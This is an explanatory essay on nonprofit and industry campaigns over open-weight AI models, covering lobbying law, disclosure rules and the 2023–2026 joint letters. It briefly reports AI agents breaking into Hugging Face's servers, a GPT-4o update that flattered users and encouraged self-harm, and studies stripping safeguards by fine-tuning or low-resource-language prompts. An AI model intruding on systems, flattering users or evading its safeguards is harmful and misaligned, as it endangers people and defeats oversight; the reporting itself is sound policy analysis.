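# Nonprofit campaigns for and against open AI models: who lobbied, who paid, and whose interests they served

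## Open models and the nonprofits that lobby about them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The companies that built most of the best-known AI systems instead keep the models on their own computers and sell access to them. Since 2023 the United States and the European Union have been deciding whether the law should restrict the release of weights, and nonprofits have lobbied on every side.

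Openness groups want the release of model weights to stay legal. They include Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser; the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software; and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own models. Safety groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, want binding rules against catastrophic AI risk, though only some of them want limits on open weights. Trade associations and some think tanks defend open models for the sake of competition and national strength. Other campaigners think laws should not be based on whether a model is open or closed.

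### What a developer gives up

A model's weights are numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model's outputs fit what its developer wants. Training accounts for much of the cost of developing a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who has the finished weights doesn't have to pay for that training. They can run the model as it is or train it a little further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. US officials noted in the Department of Commerce's February 2024 press release, *NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models*, that this can make new uses possible but can also remove safeguards.

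The developer of a closed model can see what people ask of it, because the requests go through servers that the developer oversees. It can refuse some of them, ban a customer, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once it has published the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered its users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people went on to download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected one,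 but it could not have made anyone switch. It also could not have monitored how people used the faulty one, since someone who runs a model on their own machine sends nothing back to the developer.

Developers still have some ways to limit misuse of an open model. They can write conditions into the licence, though Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that these are hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore. They can ask Hugging Face to take down a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues observe that this puts off casual users, but a determined one can find a copy elsewhere. If people run the model through a commercial hosting company, the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with the host.

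Careful developers therefore do most of their safety work before release. They filter dangerous material out of the training data, test versions they have deliberately made less safe, and let small groups try the model first. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends suspending a release whenever a model crosses a red line. If the developer discovers the danger only after release, the framework offers no remedy in the model itself, and hosts, users and everyone else downstream must deal with it.

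### Open-weight, open-source and closed

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model, meaning people can send it requests but cannot obtain its weights.

Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights, because the developer must also supply the code and information about the training data, and let people reuse and modify everything freely. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, are among the clearest examples, since they include their training data and training code as well as their weights. Meta's Llama models fall short because Meta restricts their use and does not release the training code. People still disagree about the exact terms of the standard, particularly how much of the training data a developer must publish. Bengio and colleagues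 describe seven levels of openness, from a model that no outsider can access to one with everything public.

Reporters and officials often use "open-source" and "open-weight" as synonyms. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a 2026 CBS News explainer, classes Kimi as both, on the looser test that its source code is public. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, finds the same habit in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and a similar one in the EU's AI Act. In a statute, this can make it unclear whether an exemption for "open-source" models covers a company that has published only its weights.

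A company can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through a technique called distillation. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. If the company then publishes its model, some of the closed model's abilities become available in a form that nobody can withdraw. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, reported in July 2026 that Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. China has rejected claims that its developers used distillation unfairly.

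### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a released model adds beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools allow. Kapoor and colleagues built the framework that most of this debate now uses. They criticized earlier studies for showing that open models could do something alarming, such as give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, without checking whether a web search would turn up the same information.

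Their method starts with a specific threat and the people who might carry it out. The analyst then estimates how much of that harm already happens without open models and how well society already defends against it. Next, the analyst assesses how much harm open models add and whether new defences could handle it. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for attacks on software and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers had automated tools for finding software flaws long before language models, and defenders can use the same tools to find and patch those flaws. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that open models had helped attackers do better. Photoshop had made fake sexual images possible for years, but once someone has fine-tuned an open image model on a particular person,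 a novice can produce such pictures on a laptop and easily get round guardrails that a closed service could enforce. Kapoor and colleagues saw no easy defence against this.

The low figure for software flaws rested on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. AI has since become far better at hacking. In 2026, according to CBS News, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on closed models blocked the work. The comparison needs to be redone before the 2024 conclusion can be applied to the present, and it is not obvious how the answer would change.

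A deeper difficulty is that the baseline rises, because each release joins the "existing tools" against which analysts measure the next. If each of ten successive releases adds 5% to the risk that existed the day before, each looks tolerable on its own, but together they raise the risk by about 63%. Bengio and colleagues point out this problem, and Kapoor and colleagues separately concede that their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, nevertheless treats the risks of open models as marginal risks throughout its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024).

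### How much a nonprofit may lobby

The word "foundation" in a group's name is a poor guide to its legal form. US tax law classifies nonprofits under different paragraphs of section 501(c) of the Internal Revenue Code, and a group's paragraph determines how much it may lobby and whom it must tell about its donors. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2025), a guide for Congress, sets out the rules.

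Charities fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, and in exchange lobbying may be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. A charity may not support or oppose candidates at all. Charities that get their money from many sources, such as the Mozilla Foundation, are public charities. Those funded by a single family or company are private foundations, such as Good Ventures, through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give.

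"Substantial" has no fixed meaning. Courts have accepted lobbying at between 5% and 20% of a charity's spending, depending on the circumstances. A public charity can instead choose the sliding scale described on the IRS page *Measuring lobbying activity*. It may then spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of annual outlay, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a limit of $1 million, which a charity reaches at $17 million of spending. A group with a $2 million budget may spend $250,000. Only a quarter of the allowance, $62,500 in this case, may go on grassroots lobbying, meaning appeals to the public to press legislators. A group that exceeds its limits pays a 25% tax on the excess, and if it regularly overspends by more than half, it can lose its exemption.

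These limits are less restrictive than they seem, because they don't cover much of what a layman would call lobbying. Chung lists exceptions for nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, and contact with executive agencies on matters other than legislation. A charity that answers an agency's call for comments on AI policy will usually use none of its lobbying allowance. Most think tanks rely on the research exception. In the United States, a think tank is normally a 501(c)(3) that produces analysis, not a separate legal category. It may argue for a policy in print as long as the work presents the facts fairly enough for readers to form their own view.

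Private foundations cannot use the sliding scale and must generally pay a 20% tax on any lobbying expenditure, plus a further 100% if they fail to correct it in time. Managers who knowingly approved the spending can owe tax personally. Foundations also may not earmark grants for lobbying, and the IRS counts an oral understanding as earmarking.

A foundation may support a charity that lobbies. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells its funder it lobbies a state legislature on mental health law. The foundation owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on that lobbying, because the grant was not earmarked for it. The IRS's *Specific project grants* covers grants for a particular project, where the foundation may give up to the part of the budget that is not lobbying. If a project costs $500,000 and $100,000 of that is lobbying,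 the foundation can pay up to $400,000 and the charity must find the rest elsewhere. These arrangements are lawful and ordinary, so the absence of an earmark shows little about whether foundation money made a campaign possible.

Advocacy organisations use section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. They may lobby without limit for their stated purpose, and the IRS accepts lobbying as their main activity. They may also take part in elections if this is not their main activity, but their donors get no charitable deduction. Many campaigns run both a 501(c)(4) and a 501(c)(3) charity, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund. The Supreme Court described this arrangement in 1983, when it upheld the limit on charities' lobbying. The justices reasoned that Congress had not silenced anyone, since a group could lobby through a 501(c)(4) and do its other work through a 501(c)(3).

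Trade associations, organized under section 501(c)(6), may also lobby without limit, and they openly serve their members' business interests. Membership foundations are harder to classify. Companies pay them dues and in return help govern shared projects, often open-source software. The best known, the Linux Foundation, is legally a 501(c)(6), like an industry lobby, while some other software foundations are charities.

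### Which donors stay secret

The European Union does not cap lobbying but relies on the Transparency Register, which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission run under a joint agreement of 2021. A group must register to meet a commissioner or obtain a long-term pass to the Parliament. What it must publish depends more on whether it represents commercial interests than on its legal form. The table compares the European rules with the American ones for donors of $5,000 or more.

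| Kind of nonprofit | Who learns donors' names in the US | What it publishes in the EU register |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | The IRS and the public | Total budget, and the names of its largest donors |
| Public charity, including most think tanks | The IRS only | The same |
| Advocacy organisation, 501(c)(4) | Nobody, unless the IRS asks to see the group's records | The same |
| Trade association, or a membership foundation in that form | Nobody, unless the IRS asks to see the group's records | Usually an estimate of its yearly lobbying costs |

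A nonprofit that registers to lobby in Brussels must name its "largest" donors, defined as those who give more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of its budget. An American 501(c)(4) that registers there may have to name a donor it can keep secret at home. A group with a budget of €20 million, however, need not name someone who gave it €1.9 million.

Donor secrecy in the United States is also incomplete. Foundations and charities list the grants they make in their annual returns, so researchers can often find a gift in the giver's return. A rich individual or a company can give directly to a 501(c)(4) without leaving a public record. Political organisations under section 527 of the tax code, which exist to influence elections, must publish their contributors, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*.

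### Chronology

- October 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI directs the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights.
- December 2023: EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, which exempts open models from some of its duties.
- February 2024: The NTIA opens a public consultation; it receives 332 comments and in July advises monitoring open models, without restricting them for now.
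- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill that Nobel and colleagues think developers of the most advanced open models could not have obeyed.
- July 2025: The Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorses open-source and open-weight models.
- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3, and officials in Washington consider limits on Chinese open models.

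## The case for open models as a public good

Most public-interest groups that defend open models were defending open software or open knowledge long before anyone could download a language model. Creative Commons writes licences that let people share their work freely, and the Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group, campaigned on encryption, copyright and control of the internet before they took up AI. These groups tend to see model weights as similar to source code and scientific papers, which more people can check and improve once they are public.

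Supporters of open models argue that outsiders find faults that developers miss or would rather not look for, and that they often need the weights to do it. They also argue that a handful of companies should not decide who may use the technology and for what, and that a government that controls the publication of weights is controlling speech, so it needs strong evidence that publication does harm.

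### Two joint letters

Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in late 2023, the same week that President Biden issued his executive order on AI and the British government held an international summit on AI safety. More than 1,500 people had signed it by 7 November, according to Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), and the count later passed 1,800.

The signatories granted that criminals can abuse open models and that careless companies can deploy them badly, but said the same is true of proprietary technology. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and called the belief that only tight private control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. They asked for investment in open source and open science to help independent researchers,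 regulators and new companies, but did not propose a law.

The first signatories listed include the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, and the heads of the Center for Democracy & Technology, Creative Commons and the Open Source Initiative. Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI also signed. Some signatories had money at stake, including two senior researchers at Meta, three people from Mistral (a French company that publishes model weights), and an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories said they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI, so signing committed them to little.

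Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology drafted the second, more specific letter, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency* (2024). They sent it on 25 March 2024, two days before the NTIA's deadline for comments on open models. Communications Daily's *Groups Tell NTIA to Seek Diverse Agency Input for AI Consultation* (2024) names ten of the 47 signatories, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Fight for the Future, which campaign for digital rights, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group.

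The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, signed and posted the joint statement *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The signatories wanted policy to preserve the benefits of open models, rest on clear evidence of marginal risk, and address any such risk narrowly. They wrote that when someone claims open models help disinformation campaigns, the government should compare those models with DALL-E 3, a closed image generator, and with Photoshop. They asked officials to find better signs of danger than the amount of computing power used in training. They also wanted the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science to have a say alongside the national security agencies.

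The signatories were most worried about export controls. Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, had said in December 2023 that a team was working out what to do about large language models. The signatories thought that broad controls on weights would do economic damage, might not work and might be unconstitutional. They accepted that openness may sometimes make risks worse, and did not claim that it is always beneficial.

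### Finding faults from outside

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) made this argument at length in its comments to the NTIA. It began by comparing open models to open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report a bug, but conceded that the comparison is loose. Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. The faults that matter in a model are usually harmful answers, which are harder to trace than ordinary bugs. A developer also can't make anyone install a fix.

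A narrower argument for open models is that auditors can test them more thoroughly. An auditor without the weights can only send a model questions and read the answers, which is called black-box testing. Small changes in wording can change the results, and the auditor finds only the problems they thought to look for. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which inputs push the model towards a harmful answer and see which parts of a question influenced its answer.

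The Center's best example is a study of racial bias. Researchers found that GPT-4, a closed OpenAI model, was more likely to suggest a death sentence for a defendant whose statement was in African American English than for one whose statement was in standard English. Among the models they tested, larger ones showed more of this hidden bias, and training on human feedback could mask it. But they could not run all their tests on GPT-4, because OpenAI's service gave the probabilities of only the five most likely next words.

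Researchers also depend on a company's permission to study its closed models. More than 300 of them signed an open letter complaining that AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts and changed their terms of service to deter some kinds of testing. Open models can help researchers test closed ones. Researchers used Vicuna, a chatbot built from Meta's Llama, to develop attacks and then tried them on GPT-4.

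Even if all of this is true, a company could give a few hundred vetted auditors full access under contract without releasing the weights to everyone. The Center would answer that the company then picks its own examiners. But a law could take that choice away, so the argument supports a legal right of access for researchers at least as well as it supports publication.

### Who controls the models

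Few organisations can afford to train a leading model. The Center for Democracy & Technology feared the effects of everyone renting models from those few. If many employers or lenders rely on one model, the same people may be rejected everywhere. The Center also feared that a few companies would decide what knowledge and expression their models allow, much as social media companies decide what people may post.

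Published weights let people adapt a model without asking its developer. Researchers have used Llama 2 to build models for Southeast Asian languages, and some models are small enough to run on a laptop, so the user's data never leaves it. EleutherAI argued to the NTIA that people close to where a model is used can set their own restrictions, study its behaviour and protect private information such as medical records. It also argued that restrictions on weights would be burdensome and achieve little. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarizes this submission. The Wikimedia Foundation hoped that open models, together with the infrastructure to run them, could help places that have historically had less access to knowledge.

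Not all supporters of open models expect them to break up the industry. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), writing for a programme at a Washington think tank in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, judged that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks, but accepted that the models would do little about the concentrated markets in computing power and specialized hardware. A hospital that runs Llama on its own machines no longer depends on Meta's servers, but it still depends on Meta to publish the next version.

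### Publication as speech

Through the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, which included posting its code online. The Center for Democracy & Technology draws its constitutional argument for open models from two lawsuits over that rule. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, another appeals court compared the licence requirement to making mathematicians ask permission before publishing equations, though it later withdrew that opinion.

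The Center concluded from these cases that courts would probably treat a requirement to get a licence before publishing weights as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which courts presume is unconstitutional. The Center expected courts to be more likely to uphold rules that apply after publication and duties to disclose plain facts about a model. It expected rules on using models in hiring, housing or lending to raise the fewest problems.

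The weak point in the comparison with source code is that people cannot read weights, and the judges in the encryption cases cared that people can read code. The Center replied that weights capture patterns in a vast amount of human expression and that anyone who runs them receives expression, which it offered as a prediction of what courts might decide. Even under *Junger*, the government can win if it shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce that harm, so stronger evidence of danger weakens this protection.

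Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, also made the practical objection that a model good at language is useful for almost everything, and nobody knows how to build a general-purpose tool that refuses only the bad uses. They borrowed a comparison from the writer Cory Doctorow, who argued that the nearest thing to a computer that won't run forbidden programs is a computer with spyware on it.

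### What the groups accept and what they reject

These arguments for open models are compatible with regulation. *AI Insight Forum* (Surman, 2023), a submission to the Senate by the Mozilla Foundation's president, called for binding rules that would also cover open-source developers. Surman rejected a restrictive licensing system because he thought it would turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers. He wanted liability to take account of who the developer is, because a small nonprofit cannot comply with the same demands as a large company that releases models as part of its business strategy. He also warned that some companies use talk of openness as a facade.

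The groups disagree about whether open models should be regulated more lightly. Garcia and colleagues wanted extra duties for closed systems, because those systems avoid public scrutiny, and suggested testing and certification for open ones. Trivedi and Meysenburg wanted the same basic requirements for every foundation model. They reasoned that openness would be a poor basis for a law because nobody agrees on what "open" means.

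Mozilla's position shifted slightly. Mozilla (2024) summarized the March letter as arguing, among its main points, that policy should focus more on applications of AI than on models. Four months earlier, Surman had told senators to be sceptical of claims that only applications need regulation, since some faults enter a model during development. The two positions are compatible if developers should be liable for faulty models but free to publish them.

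All of them accept the marginal-risk test, but they don't always get the same result. Trivedi and Meysenburg applied it and found that people were using open image models to make sexual images of children, a measurable harm for which nobody had a decisive solution. The Center for Democracy & Technology was less sure that large open models added to this harm, because small, specialized open models could produce the same material and would be hard to stop. The Center was counting earlier open releases as part of the background, which is the rising-baseline problem.

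They also accept monitoring. When the NTIA advised the government in July 2024 to monitor open models without restricting them, Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* welcomed the advice, as did Public Knowledge. The Center had already asked the government to prepare for the possibility that a future model would cross a threshold of serious marginal risk. It did not define that threshold, which leaves room for disagreement about when monitoring should lead to action.

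### Can an open model have safeguards?

These groups usually say they want openness with responsible safeguards. One objection is that the phrase makes no sense, because if anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model's refusals away, the safeguards restrict only people who were never going to misuse it.

The Center for Democracy & Technology replied that safeguards on closed models break too. In one experiment, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune, largely lost their safeguards after researchers fine-tuned them on fewer than 100 harmful examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably more likely to give harmful answers. Another team defeated GPT-4's safeguards 95% of the time after fine-tuning it on 340 examples. A third team, without fine-tuning, translated harmful requests into languages for which GPT-4 had little training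 data, such as Zulu and Hmong, and got through 79% of the time by combining languages.

The Center also listed scandals that began with closed products. People used a Microsoft image tool to make fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift, and someone used ElevenLabs software to imitate President Biden's voice in robocalls. Microsoft then adjusted its filters, and ElevenLabs blocked the user. The Center acknowledged that developers can't take either step once they have published a model's weights.

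The experiments therefore show that closed models' safeguards can fail, but not that they do nothing. All of the experiments also tested models from 2023 or earlier. After the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, closed models' guardrails were strict enough to block the company's own investigators. That episode supports the groups' claim that defenders sometimes need a model that no company can restrict, but it counts against their claim that open and closed safeguards are about equally weak.

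The better reply is that safeguards don't have to depend on the model refusing requests. The Center pointed out that companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and social networks can limit the spread of fake images. Developers can also release a model in stages, or hold back one with risky capabilities until they have tested it further. The Center supports these choices when developers make them voluntarily, but has constitutional concerns about the government requiring them.

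EleutherAI has since worked on a third option, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In August 2025 its researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute published *Deep Ignorance*, a study in which they removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of several small models. The filtered models resisted learning the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training, and their other abilities were not noticeably worse. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a determined attacker with more computing power could train them for longer. Openness with safeguards is therefore a coherent position, but developers can do little if they misjudge a model before release.

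### The quarrel over the word "open"

The signatories of Mozilla's 2023 joint statement put off the question of what "open" means. The Open Source Initiative tried to settle it in October 2024 with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. According to a May 2025 letter that the Open Source Initiative helped to write, a system qualifies only if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. Developers should preferably release the training data too, but where the law prevents this, they may instead describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

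Some of the oldest organisations in free software thought this conceded too much. The Free Software Foundation held that a machine-learning application is free only if its training data and processing scripts also respect users' freedoms. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, complained that the definition eroded the meaning of "open source". Programmers need a program's source code to understand and rebuild it. A model's behaviour comes largely from its training data, so on this view a model without its data is like a program without its source code.

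The Open Source Initiative answered that developers can often lawfully train on material they may not republish, such as medical records or copyrighted text. If the definition required all the data, few models would qualify. People can also modify a model without the original data by fine-tuning it.

Each side is right about a different use of openness. A start-up can adapt a model with only its weights, but outside scrutiny often requires more. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites the discovery of child abuse images in LAION, a collection of images that developers of both open and closed models train on. Researchers could find those images only because the dataset was public, since the weights of a model trained on it would not have been enough. The groups defend open weights by arguing that they allow outside scrutiny, but this argument best supports the stricter standard of openness,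 which most open-weight models fail.

Meta's Llama fails the 2024 definition, partly because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Meta rejected the definition and kept calling Llama open source. The openness groups had also disagreed among themselves about how open such models were. In March 2024 Trivedi and Meysenburg placed Llama in the most open of their four categories, but noted that it was hard to classify. Garcia and colleagues thought that publishing weights alone was closer to releasing freeware, a finished program that people may run but cannot inspect.

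Mozilla and EleutherAI have since tried to make the stricter standard easier to meet. In January 2025 they published guidance on building openly licensed datasets. That June EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, and trained two models on it that performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. A developer can therefore publish all its data and still produce a usable model, although those Llama models were already about two years old.

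In 2024 the groups mainly asked the government not to restrict open models. In the May 2025 letter, a university-led forum that includes the Open Source Initiative and Creative Commons asked the White House to fund open datasets, university computing and AI that meets the Initiative's definition of open source. The forum argued that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, showed why the United States needed more open-source systems of its own. In July 2026 Mozilla signed an industry letter supporting open models.

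## The case for open models as competition and national strength

Other defenders of open models care more about prices, customers and America's position in the world than about outside scrutiny and free speech. Most of them are closer to industry than Mozilla or the Center for Democracy & Technology. The Linux Foundation hosts open-source projects that rival companies work on together. IBM and Meta set up the AI Alliance in December 2023 with about 50 companies, universities and research bodies. It runs shared technical projects and promotes what IBM calls precision regulation, meaning rules for risky uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a trade association of companies that sell software to other businesses. Several think tanks that favour free markets or light regulation also defend open models, including the R Street Institute, the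 Abundance Institute, the Center for Data Innovation and the Manhattan Institute.

Supporters argue that open models make AI cheaper, because many companies can offer the same model, and that a customer who holds the weights doesn't depend on one supplier. They add that people who defend computer systems need models they can run and adapt themselves, and that if American companies don't release open models, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones.

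### The letter of 24 July 2026

Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, while officials in Washington were considering limits on Chinese models. The signatories did not mention China or Moonshot (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*).

The signatories began with the programmers who shared their code in the 1980s and whose successors wrote much of the software that now runs the internet. They wrote that America's lead in AI will depend on how far the technology spreads through the economy, not on one leading model. With open weights, a company can use a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for the most capable one only when a problem needs it. It can also keep its data on its own machines and change suppliers without losing what it has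 built. Companies that start from the same weights compete with one another, and the signatories expected this competition to reach cloud services, chips and applications as well as models.

They conceded that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This goes further than Mozilla's 2023 statement, whose signatories said that proprietary technology carries the same dangers. They answered that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. That argument applies to hacking, but they did not discuss biological weapons or fake sexual images, where giving the victim the same model does little good.

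The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They did not say what evidence would be enough to justify a restriction.

The signatories also defended distillation as a common way to improve and test models. They accepted that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate worry, but wanted narrow legal and commercial remedies. The White House had drawn a similar line in April. Its memorandum accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but described legitimate distillation as important, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The signatories did not say whether they would call it unlawful for a paying customer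 to train a rival model on a supplier's answers in breach of the supplier's terms, and they might not have agreed. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which signed, had warned against distillation.

Published counts of signatories vary widely because the list kept growing. NVIDIA's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the launch version of 24 July, has 25 names. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published the next day, gives 32 and already includes OpenAI. Cybersecurity Dive reported 76 on 27 July, after Google joined over the weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives more than 270 on 3 August.

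Few of these signatories are nonprofits. The Linux Foundation, Mozilla and the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group for start-ups, signed at the launch, alongside Meta, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. EleutherAI signed later, as did LMSYS, the research group that built Vicuna, and the Open Compute Project Foundation, through which companies share data-centre hardware designs. The AI Alliance is not on Microsoft's list, although IBM and Meta are. BSA is not on it either, but made much the same case separately.

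Several groups that had defended open models in 2023 and 2024 also did not sign the 2026 letter, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Creative Commons and the Open Source Initiative. They may not have been asked. But most of the signers were now from industry, with a few nonprofit allies, whereas civil society groups had led the 2024 letter to the Commerce Department with some industry support.

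### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which focuses on the argument about defence. Almost all of its 37 founding members were companies. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists the foundation itself among them, alongside Microsoft, Palantir and Siemens. Mozilla and EleutherAI joined later, and by 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent at the launch.

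Members share tools for securing AI agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks. Nvidia contributed a framework for building a harness, the software that controls what a model can see and do. On 4 August the Linux Foundation published draft guidelines under which companies would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence, so that others could learn which controls had failed. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes this work and lists dozens of other contributions.

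The alliance also lobbies governments. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* asks them to treat open models as defensive assets and warns that blanket restrictions would leave a few closed providers in control. The alliance's engineering work is a good reason to publish its tools but a weaker reason to publish model weights, because many of the tools would work equally well around a closed model. NVIDIA itself wrote that security depends on the whole system, not just on whether the weights are open.

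The alliance's best evidence for open weights is the break-in at Hugging Face. Closed models refused to help the investigators, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents, and contained the intrusion. Defenders can also train open models for particular jobs. CrowdStrike, a security company, fine-tuned a small Nvidia model to write queries for investigating attacks, and the model reached 96% accuracy.

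Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open models but rejected the claim that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he thought the opposite "at least as likely". A company with closed models could solve Hugging Face's problem by vetting defenders in advance and loosening its guardrails for them. Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws.

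R Street Institute's *Model Panic* replies that Anthropic controlled access to its model but not to the ability. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, had comparable results from older open-weight models, several of which they ran in parallel on the same software. The comparison slightly favors the open models, since it is probably easier to find flaws in a program after someone else has shown that they are there. If defenders can get this ability from open models, so can attackers, and what matters is which side uses it faster. The Hugging Face case shows that defenders sometimes need an open model, but not how often attackers benefit from one or which side is faster.

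### Cheaper models and who pays for them

BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, argued in the group's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) that restrictions on open models would raise costs, because companies would have to send every job to the most expensive systems. She wrote that software companies build with both open and closed models, and that their customers want to choose between them.

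Open models are cheap partly because their developers don't control who sells access to them. Anyone with enough servers can offer the same model, so hosting companies undercut one another until the price approaches the cost of computing. This competition also affects companies that never use an open model. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which makes coding software, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices.

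The competition that lowers the price of using an open model also makes it hard for the developer to recover its training costs, because the developer earns nothing when another company hosts the model. Developers therefore need another reason to publish. Nvidia gains from every popular release because it sells chips that people use to run open models. A government may also pay for development. Customers benefit either way, but the supply of good open models depends on sponsors whose interests can change.

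Some of the White House's allies consider the Chinese models too cheap to be fair competition. Trade lawyers call it dumping when a state-backed company sells below cost to damage a foreign industry. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats dumping as the more plausible complaint, but rejects the broader idea that customers are wrong to choose a cheaper model. The test is hard to apply to free downloads, because American open models are also below cost by that measure. An accuser would have to show that the Chinese state paid for the models and meant to harm American companies.

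### Losing the field to China

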